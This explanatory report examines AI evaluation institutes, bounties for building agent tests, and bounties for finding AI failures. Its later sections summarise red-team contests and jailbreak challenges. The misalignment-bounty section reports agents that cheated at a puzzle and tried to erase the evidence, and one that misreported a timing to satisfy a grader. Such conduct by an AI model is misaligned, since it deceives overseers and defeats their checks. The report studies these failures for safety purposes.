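AISI's access therefore now depends on the US government's consent as well as the developers' goodwill. Britain wants common international safety standards, while President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. A serious dispute between the two governments over regulation could cost AISI its access again, even if its relations with the companies are good.

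### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute's work on Chinese models shows how a government can shape what its institute tests. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the institute, CAISI, to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. That September CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks and ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers.

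CAISI reported these main results:

| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Openly malicious requests, using a common method of getting past refusals | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
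| Malicious instructions designed to divert an agent from its task | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them |
| Narratives of the Chinese Communist Party that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American models. It also found that the model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English.

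Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as a sign of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI. His remarks made it easy to see the evaluation as part of a trade contest. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), the software developer Eric Hartford argued that the evaluation was a political attack on openly shared models. He said CAISI had produced no evidence of hidden malicious code or of the downloaded models sending users' data to China.

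CAISI's defenders can reply that it measured how easily an attacker could take control of an agent. A company that gives an agent access to its email needs to know this, whether or not anyone hid malicious code in the agent. Other researchers can also download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests. A July 2026 study by Britain's AISI also put the best Chinese open-weight models several months behind the American frontier on cyber tasks, which supports CAISI's findings on capability.

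But accurate measurements do not show that CAISI chose its questions fairly. It tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but not whether they repeated the American government's. Its topics followed the Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary then used the results to promote American products. Readers have good reason to take the 94% figure seriously, but less reason to treat the tests as a whole as a neutral guide to which country's models are better.

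CAISI also risked little by criticising DeepSeek harshly. Anyone could download the models, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them. Its criticism is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an American developer whose next unreleased model it hoped to test.

### New names and new remits

Both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. When the British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Ministers wanted the institute to examine Anthropic's models while they were seeking a partnership with the company, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody acted on it.

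The American change went further. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new duties included evaluating foreign rivals' AI and helping to protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. That last duty makes CAISI partly an advocate for the companies it evaluates.

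The American government then moved back towards testing, and in May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Officials said they had renegotiated the agreements reached under Biden, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The institute's remit had thus changed twice in under two years, each time to match the administration's priorities.

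Britain's AISI has changed its work less than its new name might suggest. It still studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain", but also believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

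The letter is evidence that AISI is independent of developers, because it is a frank warning about an industry that AISI relies on for access. It is much weaker evidence of independence from ministers. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the day after its date, while arguing for an international agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His office published it the same day. A letter that undermined the Prime Minister's policy would be a better test, but no law would oblige anyone to publish it.

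### Safeguards that other public bodies have

Governments often need unwelcome advice from bodies that they fund, and Britain has several ways of protecting the people who give it.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, has a legal duty to publish them and complete discretion over how it prepares them. Its chair serves a five-year term, and a committee of MPs can veto the chair's appointment or dismissal. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and so never has to seek reappointment. Parliament approves the audit office's budget, so a minister cannot cut it in response to a critical report.

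A body can have some of this protection while remaining part of a government department. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law protects the independence of its investigations and requires it to publish its final reports.

AISI has none of these protections in law. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers control its budget and can change its remit, as they did in 2025. Parliament's oversight of it is also weak. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during a recess, when the MPs would be away. The American institute is even closer to its government, because the White House helps manage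 it.

A duty to publish would help reduce AISI's dependence on both government and developers. If the law required AISI to report on every model it tested, with only the dangerous details removed, a developer could not treat a harsh report as a hostile choice, and a minister could not suppress it. But while access remains voluntary, developers might respond by withholding their models, so the duty would work much better if AISI also had a legal right of access.

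The European Union has gone furthest towards such a right. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. The office therefore depends less on developers' goodwill. But it is part of the Commission, which also sets AI policy and promotes the European AI industry, so it is no more separate from its government than AISI is.

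## How do bounties for building evaluations work?

A bounty for building evaluations is an open offer to pay outsiders for new tests. METR was running one by March 2024, and AISI announced another on 5 November 2024. METR stopped accepting new submissions on 18 November. Both organisations wanted realistic AI agent tasks that no model had seen before and that a computer could score, but they set the price in quite different ways.

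### Why evaluators run short of tasks

According to *Desiderata*, METR's criteria for its bounty, the tasks together should measure an agent's general "ability to do things in the world and achieve goals". METR reasoned that if an agent can carry out expert projects lasting several days, checking a few specific disaster scenarios will not show that it is safe. It therefore wanted tasks from software engineering, hacking, machine learning research and several other fields.

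The tasks also have to be spread evenly in difficulty. If half of them took a person an hour and the other half took a week, a steadily improving model's score would jump, stay nearly flat for a long time, and then jump again. Tasks should also be hard for different reasons. If every task involves logging in to a website, one small fix to the agent's browser could raise all the scores at once.

A small set of tasks also gives imprecise results. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous abstractapplic (2025) tried redoing METR's time horizon analysis with only the tasks METR had kept fully private. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that cutting 170 tasks to 32 widens the margin of error by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. By the same rule, halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Kwa said METR had made "the fewest tasks we could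 to get acceptable error bars" because good ones are so expensive. It had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, which means having people attempt the tasks to find out how long they take.

AISI was short of tests as well. Its research unit wanted outside evaluations to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's website for public contracts.

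A bounty can reach someone who has one good idea for a test but doesn't want to change jobs. Hiring more staff helps, but a team of AI researchers is unlikely to include someone who knows how criminals move money or how a chip factory works. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, the invitation to a London event supporting AISI's bounty, asked for people with experience in chip manufacturing, digital forensics and consumer finance.

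### METR's bounty, from idea to payment

METR's *Introduction* to the scheme offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, and sometimes more for a particularly valuable one. METR had used a similar formula in March 2024, offering three times what the professional would earn, plus a bonus. At that time it also offered $20 for a good idea and $200 for a good specification, according to *Join the AI evaluation tasks bounty hackathon*, an invitation to a task-writing weekend that Apart, an AI safety research group, organised with METR.

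A specification described the agent's instructions and resources, the steps of the task, the likely difficulties, the time a person would need and the scoring method. According to its *Specification*, METR promised to say within a few days whether the task was ready to build. It recommended that contributors get this feedback at least once per task, so that they could fix a bad design before they spent much time on it.

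METR preferred tasks that would take a professional six to eight hours. It did not want tasks much longer than ten hours, and set an absolute limit of about forty. An AI agent's success at a task had to be worrying, or its failure reassuring. METR preferred ordinary difficulties, such as messy data and unhelpful search results, to clever puzzles, because an agent operating freely in the world would mostly face ordinary ones.

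Many of its other criteria were meant to prevent agents from succeeding without the ability being tested. Writing an interpreter for a newly invented language is a better task than writing one for Python, because the code for a Python interpreter is public and models have probably trained on it. If a difficult forensic investigation ends in a yes-or-no question, the agent can guess, so METR suggested hiding a random ten-character string for it to find. Scoring had to be automatic and, ideally, give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. METR also wanted tasks to look harmless where possible, because if a model refuses to hack a website, the evaluator can't tell whether it was able to.

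The contributor then had to find somebody else to try the finished task. METR's *Quality Assurance* rules called for a tester with the relevant skills and no inside knowledge, working with the same files and tools as the agent. The tester timed the work and logged progress at regular intervals. Such a run often reveals missing files, unclear instructions and loopholes. METR made exceptions for tasks that people had already tried, such as an old homework assignment, and for tasks too long to test in full. For long tasks, the tester could take hints and estimate the total time. The contributor and tester could split the money however they liked.

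Throughout the process, contributors had to keep details off the public web, keep their files private and turn off their ChatGPT history. METR advised against using other AI assistants unless contributors could make sure that the company would not train on the conversation. According to Safe AI Lausanne, a local group that promoted the weekend event, participants also had to sign an agreement on intellectual property and data security.

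METR had little means of enforcing any of this. It listed abstractapplic's task as fully private, and abstractapplic had neither reused the idea elsewhere nor shared a solution, but they pointed out that METR could hardly have known if they had. Every outside author is one more person who could leak a test, deliberately or not, and the leak may never be discovered.

### AISI's two stages

AISI first asked applicants for a design, which a member of its technical staff reviewed. Applicants who passed received £2,000 for computing, agreed a timetable and got feedback as they built the evaluation. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. It extended the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than expected. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025.

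The scheme covered only evaluations of autonomous agents, such as tests of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet. AISI also offered to buy or license better agent scaffolds.

To help newcomers, AISI answered questions at two online sessions and offered to put applicants with similar ideas in touch. The Arcadia Impact event drew 49 people, who heard talks from AISI and Apollo Research and then spent an afternoon working on designs. It had its own judges and a £3,400 prize pool, separate from AISI's decisions.

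*Getting started with model evaluations* is a blog post by a would-be applicant who discovered the bounty two days before the deadline. The applicant found Inspect, AISI's testing software, easy to get running, but was much less sure what a good evaluation looks like, or whether a handful of prompts that break a model would be enough. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the rest of the evidence that writing the code is not the hardest part.

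The quality rules come from *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues. Every submission had to run in Inspect and be scored automatically. The author had to show that a person or a frontier model could complete at least one sample, and had to run the evaluation on a frontier model and check the logs for technical faults. This was less work for contributors than the full human run METR required. METR also needed that run because the time a person took was part of its measurement and helped set the fee.

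Beyond its requirements, AISI recommended that authors ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier than it looks to an outsider. It also wanted some confidence that models would not master the evaluation within the next 12 to 24 months. It recommended pass or fail as the main score, with finer measures alongside.

Contributors worked in a private copy of AISI's template and invited a reviewer in when they were done. AISI moved approved evaluations to its own private collection and took over their maintenance, so contributors had to leave instructions for maintaining the code. Each submission carried a fixed string of random characters, which lets AISI detect whether the material has ended up in a model's training data. AISI published its intellectual property terms separately.

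### What the two formulas pay for

METR paid according to how long a task takes to do, so a ten-hour task earned $3,000 whether the author wrote it in an afternoon or over a month. AISI paid for the time it takes to build a task. Its payments of £3,000 to £15,000, at £100 to £200 an hour, imply roughly 30 to 75 hours of work if the smallest payment used the lowest rate and the largest used the highest. Other combinations of payment and rate widen the range to 15 to 150 hours.

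Three invented tasks show how far apart the formulas can be:

| Invented task | Time to do | Time to build | METR's basic fee | AISI's hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a small program from its manual | 10 hours | 8 hours | $3,000 | £800–1,600 |
| Trace an intruder through a simulated company network | 10 hours | 60 hours | $3,000 | £6,000–12,000 |
| Tell a real server from a decoy | 20 minutes | 5 hours | $100 | £500–1,000 |

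The first and third tasks come to less than the £3,000 that AISI expected to pay for even a modest success, so AISI might have raised the payments to that amount or not wanted the tasks.

Under METR's formula, contributors earn the most per hour of effort if they already have a long task with a known but unpublished solution. This is reasonable if the evaluator lacks long tasks, but it also gives authors a reason to pad them. To discourage padding, METR asked authors to split any long task that divides cleanly in two, and allowed at most one large "hard step" in each task.

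AISI's formula protects someone who takes on an awkward simulation that needs weeks of work. But if two people build equally good tests, the slower one earns more. AISI could limit this by judging how long a task *should* have taken, and it also considered the quality of the result.

Neither formula pays well for a short test that takes little work to build but reveals a lot. An evaluator might learn more about an agent from the decoy task than from another ten hours of programming, but METR's basic fee for it would be $100, though METR could add something for unusual value. AISI reserved its higher payments for tasks that were "exceptionally high-quality and effortful", which still ties pay to effort. An evaluator could in principle pay for information, for example by rewarding tasks that separate two models with equal scores on the rest of the suite. But it would have to run many models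 to find out whether a task did this, and if the test were secret, the task's author would have to trust the evaluator's report of the results.

For an ordinary task, the two schemes probably paid about the same per hour. METR's hackathon invitation estimated that building a ten-hour task takes 6 to 12 hours, not counting quality assurance. If the tester needs the full ten hours, author and tester together work 16 to 22 hours, and the basic $3,000 comes to between $136 and $188 an hour. AISI's £100 to £200 an hour was worth roughly $127 to $254 at the exchange rate of the time. Because METR's estimate comes from an advertisement meant to recruit participants, the actual hours may well have been longer and the pay lower. In both schemes, someone whose task was rejected could receive nothing for building it.

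METR also offered to pay for effort in a separate call for code with extremely tricky bugs. Contributors would get $60 for each hour they spent putting the code into the right format, or $200 if that was more. METR wanted bugs that would take an experienced programmer at least six hours to fix, and ideally more than twenty. A twenty-hour bug that took three hours to format would earn $200, while the task bounty's formula would price it at $6,000. The lower price makes some sense, because the bug already existed and METR would pay separately if it wanted the rights to the code.

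Both formulas depend on hours that the evaluator cannot easily observe. Nobody in METR's baselining completed abstractapplic's task, so METR's estimate of its length relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic recruited. Both abstractapplic and the tester were paid more if the tester reported more hours. abstractapplic was honest and trusted the tester, but "really, really" did not trust estimates made this way. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

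If such exaggeration were common, it would inflate some payments and, more seriously, distort METR's estimates of what AI can do, which use the same hours. abstractapplic checked for this by rerunning METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, and the forecast barely changed. Either METR had corrected the estimates well, or most of the affected tasks were so hard that models failed them whatever their listed length. If the second explanation is right, the exaggeration could still distort estimates for later models, which might succeed at those tasks.

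AI assistance has since made "an hour of professional work" harder to define. METR encouraged its testers to use AI to finish faster. A job that took a tester ten hours in 2024 might take one hour with a good coding agent today, and a fee based on logged hours would fall from $3,000 to $300 for the same task. AISI's formula has the same problem with building time, because an author using an agent might finish in a day what once took two weeks.

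### What the schemes delivered

METR reported paying out over $100,000. At $300 an hour, that would buy between 42 and 56 tasks of its preferred length. Apart Research says its events led to "the creation of hundreds of Tasks for METR" and found people for METR to hire. The two figures are compatible if many of the tasks were short, or if METR did not buy them all.

METR used at least some of the work. abstractapplic's task became part of HCAST, the suite of agent tasks that supplies much of the material for METR's time horizon estimates. But a submitted task can take a long time to become usable. In January 2026 METR increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The added tasks were HCAST tasks that were not in the original analysis and had since passed METR's quality checks. METR changed or dropped other tasks because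 the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

METR has not explained why it paused the bounty. Its notice to contributors, *Pausing the Bounty*, announces an indefinite pause and invites people to send ideas or do paid contract work on tasks. This suggests METR still wanted outside help but preferred to choose the people first. Kwa's remarks about cost support this reading, since the fee for a task was only part of the expense of making it usable. But METR may have had other reasons.

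The old formula would be very expensive now. By February 2026 even the enlarged suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), meaning that the best models could do almost all of it, and METR needed much longer tasks. That April, METR reported that AI agents could already complete some programming jobs that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. At $300 an hour, a job of four 40-hour weeks would cost $48,000, and somebody would also have to spend a month testing it unless METR accepted a guess. Rebuilding an existing program avoids part of this cost. The original program already shows the right behaviour, so a task that takes weeks to complete need not take that long to set.

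AISI has not published any results from its bounty, including the number of entries or winners, the total paid, or a list of the evaluations it went on to use. It has good reason to withhold some details, since describing a secret test can spoil it, but publishing the number of winners would not spoil any tests.

Public contracts give only a rough idea of the bounty's scale. In October 2024 the government awarded a company called Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer AISI's fund for outside evaluations until the end of March 2025. The dates and purpose match the bounty, but the notice does not name it and also mentions research on models' refusals and ways around them. It is also unclear whether the £2.3 million includes payments to contributors. If all of it went to them, it would pay for about 150 tasks at £15,000 each. That December, the consulting firm Capgemini won a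 £1.875 million contract, lasting just over three months, to support AISI's work with partners who develop evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025). Without results, outsiders cannot tell whether the bounty was good value or whether another evaluator should copy it.

### Prizes, grants, contracts and staff

A prize pays for finished work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran the SafeBench competition with money from Schmidt Sciences, opening it in March 2024 and giving entrants eleven months, according to its *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. Nearly a hundred teams or individuals entered. In April 2025, three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its results were to evaluate.

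About nine in ten entries won nothing, which would be a poor bargain for anyone working only for the money. Academics had less to lose because they could publish their benchmarks whether or not they won, and some already had. AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can divert an AI agent from its task, had appeared at a leading conference before it won one of the first prizes, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. METR and AISI wanted to keep their tasks secret, so they could offer contributors less public credit and had to rely more on cash.

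Prizes can look cheaper than they are. Cybench, another first-prize winner, has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, so its $50,000 prize comes to $1,250 a challenge, less than half of what METR would have paid for a ten-hour task. But the prize did not pay for building Cybench. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, indicates that Cybench came out of the funder's November 2023 call for proposals. The British and American institutes used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, months before it won the prize. SafeBench may have encouraged other people to start building evaluations, but Cybench is better evidence for grants than for prizes.

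All eight winning benchmarks are public, so other researchers can check them for mistakes, but developers' models can also train on them.

A grant pays people before they have shown that their test works. Because the funder takes on the risk of failure, it can ask for more ambitious work than people could do in a few spare weekends. In a later call, Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take days or longer. It had seen models improve very quickly on hard tests, going from under 2% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. AISI's Challenge Fund offered research grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Contracts Finder (2025), and AISI switched to paying monthly in arrears so that small organisations would not have to wait until the end for their money. A small team can live on monthly payments more easily than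 on a bounty that pays only on success. However, a grant involves more paperwork, and a decision on a full application can take up to four weeks, with up to four more before work begins.

AISI has used a contract for larger programmes. In July 2025 it took on Rethink Priorities UK as a research and evaluations partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the value at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. There were 18 bids, and quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The bounty for autonomous-agent tests had ended less than four months earlier, but AISI has not said that the contract replaced it. The timing alone does not show that AISI had decided, as METR had, that it would rather work with people it had chosen.

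A contractor can be obliged to fix a task if a model exploits a loophole in it six months later, while a bounty winner has usually been paid and moved on. Secrets are also easier to protect in one organisation than among dozens of strangers. But a bounty can attract someone with a single excellent idea about, for example, payment fraud, who will not bid for a £5 million contract. METR later invited people to send in ideas and offered contract work to those who wanted to build them, which keeps some of the bounty's reach without committing METR to a price per hour.

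Writing tasks in-house gives an evaluator the most control, but its staff were short of time to begin with. METR wrote its shortest tasks in-house, and Kwa acknowledged that one of their problems was that Claude had written many of them. Even so, an evaluator that can't afford enough human authors will probably use AI for more of the drafting. The scarce skill would then be spotting bad tasks, so a bounty that pays for long tasks or long hours of writing would reward the wrong work.

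## What do bounties for finding failures show?

METR and AISI were buying tests they could rerun on each new model, whereas organisers of failure-finding bounties pay for proof that a system misbehaves. If a developer claims that its agent never reveals customers' records, a single confirmed leak disproves the claim.

### From software bugs to AI failures

Bounties for finding failures come from computer security. A software company lists the systems that outsiders may attack. Anyone who finds a flaw sends the company the steps needed to reproduce it, and the company checks the report, fixes the flaw and pays according to its severity. Companies paid about $57 million through the bounty platform HackerOne in 2021, according to Patrick Levermore's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *AI Safety Bounties*.

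*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers try "bias and safety bounties", because outsiders had little incentive to look for problems and no formal way to report them. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) mentions an early trial, in which Twitter offered bounties in July 2021 for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities reports one researcher's view that OpenAI's staff learned little of value from any of the entries, mainly because the company made mistakes in setting up the contest. The idea has spread slowly since then, and *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five programmes.

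Software bug bounties are a poor model for finding AI failures. A security flaw usually breaks a rule that nobody disputes, such as not showing one customer another's data, but people disagree about whether an AI system's answer is biased or dangerous. An organiser who uses a narrow definition to avoid these disputes will miss real problems. AI failures are also harder to reproduce, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the organiser has to decide how often a failure must recur before it counts.

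Deciding how much to pay for a report is also difficult. A security team can often fix a vulnerability soon after learning of it, so the company knows what it is paying for. A model's bad behaviour may last until the developer trains a new version, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. OpenAI used to exclude model safety problems from its security bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

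### The Gray Swan challenge

The largest public contest of this kind up to that time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan organised it, AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added money. Participants chatted with agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model was which, and tried to make them do 44 forbidden things, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. An automated judge scored the attempts, and AISI staff reviewed appeals. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

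About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, or one in 29. The success rate by model ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Even at these rates, participants broke every model on every behaviour, and a real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.966ⁿ, or about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and copy what works.

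The 3.4% averages experts with beginners, and polished attacks with first guesses, so it is not the chance that a skilled attacker gets through. It also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, since everyone in the contest was trying to make them misbehave. Even for the contest itself, the rate depends on the method of counting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the later paper on the same challenge, gives an average success rate of 12.7%.

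Dividing the prize money by the number of successes gives about $2.77 each, but Gray Swan paid by position on several leaderboards, not per success. Only 161 of almost 2,000 participants won anything, and the top ten took 31% of the money. The $2.77 figure leaves out the cost of judging and computing, and the unpaid hours of everyone who won nothing. It also understates the prize money paid per distinct weakness, because participants could reuse an attack with small changes, so the 62,000 successes represent far fewer weaknesses.

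The later paper is more informative about the models. Its researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours after a single attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them after 10 to 100 attacks. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

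All these models are now old, and their exact ranking was never very reliable. For instance, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests that OpenAI's o3 may have had an inflated failure rate because it entered the contest late. The collected attacks may have been more useful than the ranking. Gray Swan gave the full set to the sponsoring developers so that they could test later models, though the attacks are little use for testing a model trained on them.

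### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers agents that an attacker can hijack to harm users or leak their data, agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but OpenAI runs separate private bounties for some of them.

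To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a hijacking has to work at least half the time. This spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but the threshold is high for a security problem. An attack that worked one time in ten would harm about a hundred people if a criminal aimed it at a thousand users. According to the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the programme's detailed rules allow for less reliable attacks with serious effects, but the finder has to prove that the result was not a one-off.

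When OpenAI launched its safety bounty, the top reward was $7,500, compared with $100,000 for a security flaw (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). The $7,500 was for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested remedies, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. By November, the top security payment had risen to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

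Ordinary payments differ less than the maximums do. A few days after the launch, Quinn found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports, at an average of $500, and 417 security reports, with a recent average of about $591. But when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared later in 2026, OpenAI had rewarded only six safety reports in total, and their recent average had fallen to $250, the minimum payment.

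The essay considers three explanations for the low total: OpenAI's systems may be robust, few people may know about the scheme, or the company may be rejecting reports to save money. It favours the first. OpenAI can also move reports between its two bounties, so some safety problems may have earned rewards as security flaws. Six rewards are poor evidence for any of these explanations because the company has not explained which reports it rejects and why. What the total shows also depends on how many reports OpenAI received.

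### The misalignment bounty

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a bounty that paid for cases in which an agent pursued an unintended or unsafe goal, preferably without anyone pushing it to do so. In an advance notice, *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, Palisade offered up to $1,000 per case and promised to reproduce each one before paying.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty in which contributors submitted a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment where the organisers could run the agent again. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3, used another language model to look for misbehaviour in the logs, and then reviewed the cases themselves. Between 5 August and 9 September 2025, they received 295 submissions and rewarded nine (3%). One case earned $1,000, three earned $500 each and five earned $250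 each, for a total of $3,750.

In the top case, an agent instructed to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it instead. When the game detected this, the agent tried to remove the evidence. In another case, an agent comparing three algorithms measured one at 0.7 seconds but reported 5.21 seconds, because the script grading its report rewarded a large gap between the algorithms.

These runs are good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because contributors could revise a scenario until the agent misbehaved and the organisers did not try other wordings. Some scenarios also put quite strong pressure on the agent to misbehave. One winning prompt told the agent that judges would read only its own account of its method, and that admitting it had broken a rule would disqualify it. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately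 searching for failures differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. They published the submissions so that others could test variations.

### What an unclaimed bounty proves

A confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system never does something, but refuting the claim that it rarely does so requires measuring how often it happens. When nobody claims a bounty, the system may be safe, or nobody capable may have looked hard enough.

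If a flaw exists and each of n hunters has an independent chance q of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5%, five hunters will all miss the flaw 77% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it 0.6% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% should lower it to about 44% if five hunters find nothing, and to under 1% if a hundred find nothing.

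The calculation depends on q, which organisers rarely know. q rises with the hunters' skill and the hours they spend, and it is zero if finding the flaw requires access they do not have. Hunters who learned the same techniques tend to miss the same flaws, so a hundred of their attempts may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Anthropic built filters to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and that nobody succeeded.

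This unclaimed prize is evidence because Anthropic reported how many people tried and roughly how long they spent. But they averaged only about 16 hours each, and a well-funded group could spend far longer. The result also concerned only universal jailbreaks, so the prototype may still have answered some forbidden questions. It also refused too many harmless requests to be practical to release.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four entrants did, one of them with a technique that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the trial had ended after five days, the prize would again have gone unclaimed.

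The second trial does not show that the prototype was weak, because Anthropic had changed the system and the questions. The company also thinks the trial was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also did not update its filters during the week, as it would in normal use. On the other hand, the grader sometimes refused to grade answers, so a faulty test can affect whether someone wins a bounty. Anthropic calculated that a corrected rerun would have changed the result of 0.26% of all grading requests.

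Outsiders can say less about OpenAI's bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July 2026, OpenAI made it a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement. A year without a winner will tell the public little unless OpenAI reports how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long they tried.

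### Who writes the rules

A company that runs its own bounty decides which failures count. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and so does Google's, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic's continuing model safety bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about whose models are safer by comparing the number of rewards at these companies. OpenAI will consider other routes to user harm case by case, if there are clear steps for fixing them. That condition is sensible for getting problems fixed, but it favours small problems with known remedies over harder ones that need research.

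OpenAI also judges the reports and sets the payments at its own discretion. The judging in Gray Swan's contest was more independent of the developers, because AISI reviewed the appeals and the US institute was a co-judge. But the developers still had some control over what the public learned. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous in the published results at their developers' request.

Confidentiality has drawbacks even when it is reasonable. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules required finders to keep security flaws secret until the company allowed publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. That gives engineers time to fix a flaw before criminals can use it. A jailbreak may have no quick fix, though, so the secrecy could last much longer. Levermore worries that people who would have posted a striking failure online for free will instead send it privately to a developer in the hope of a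 reward. Policymakers would then see fewer examples of AI going wrong. He recommends that organisers publish submissions by default and publicly explain why they withhold any.

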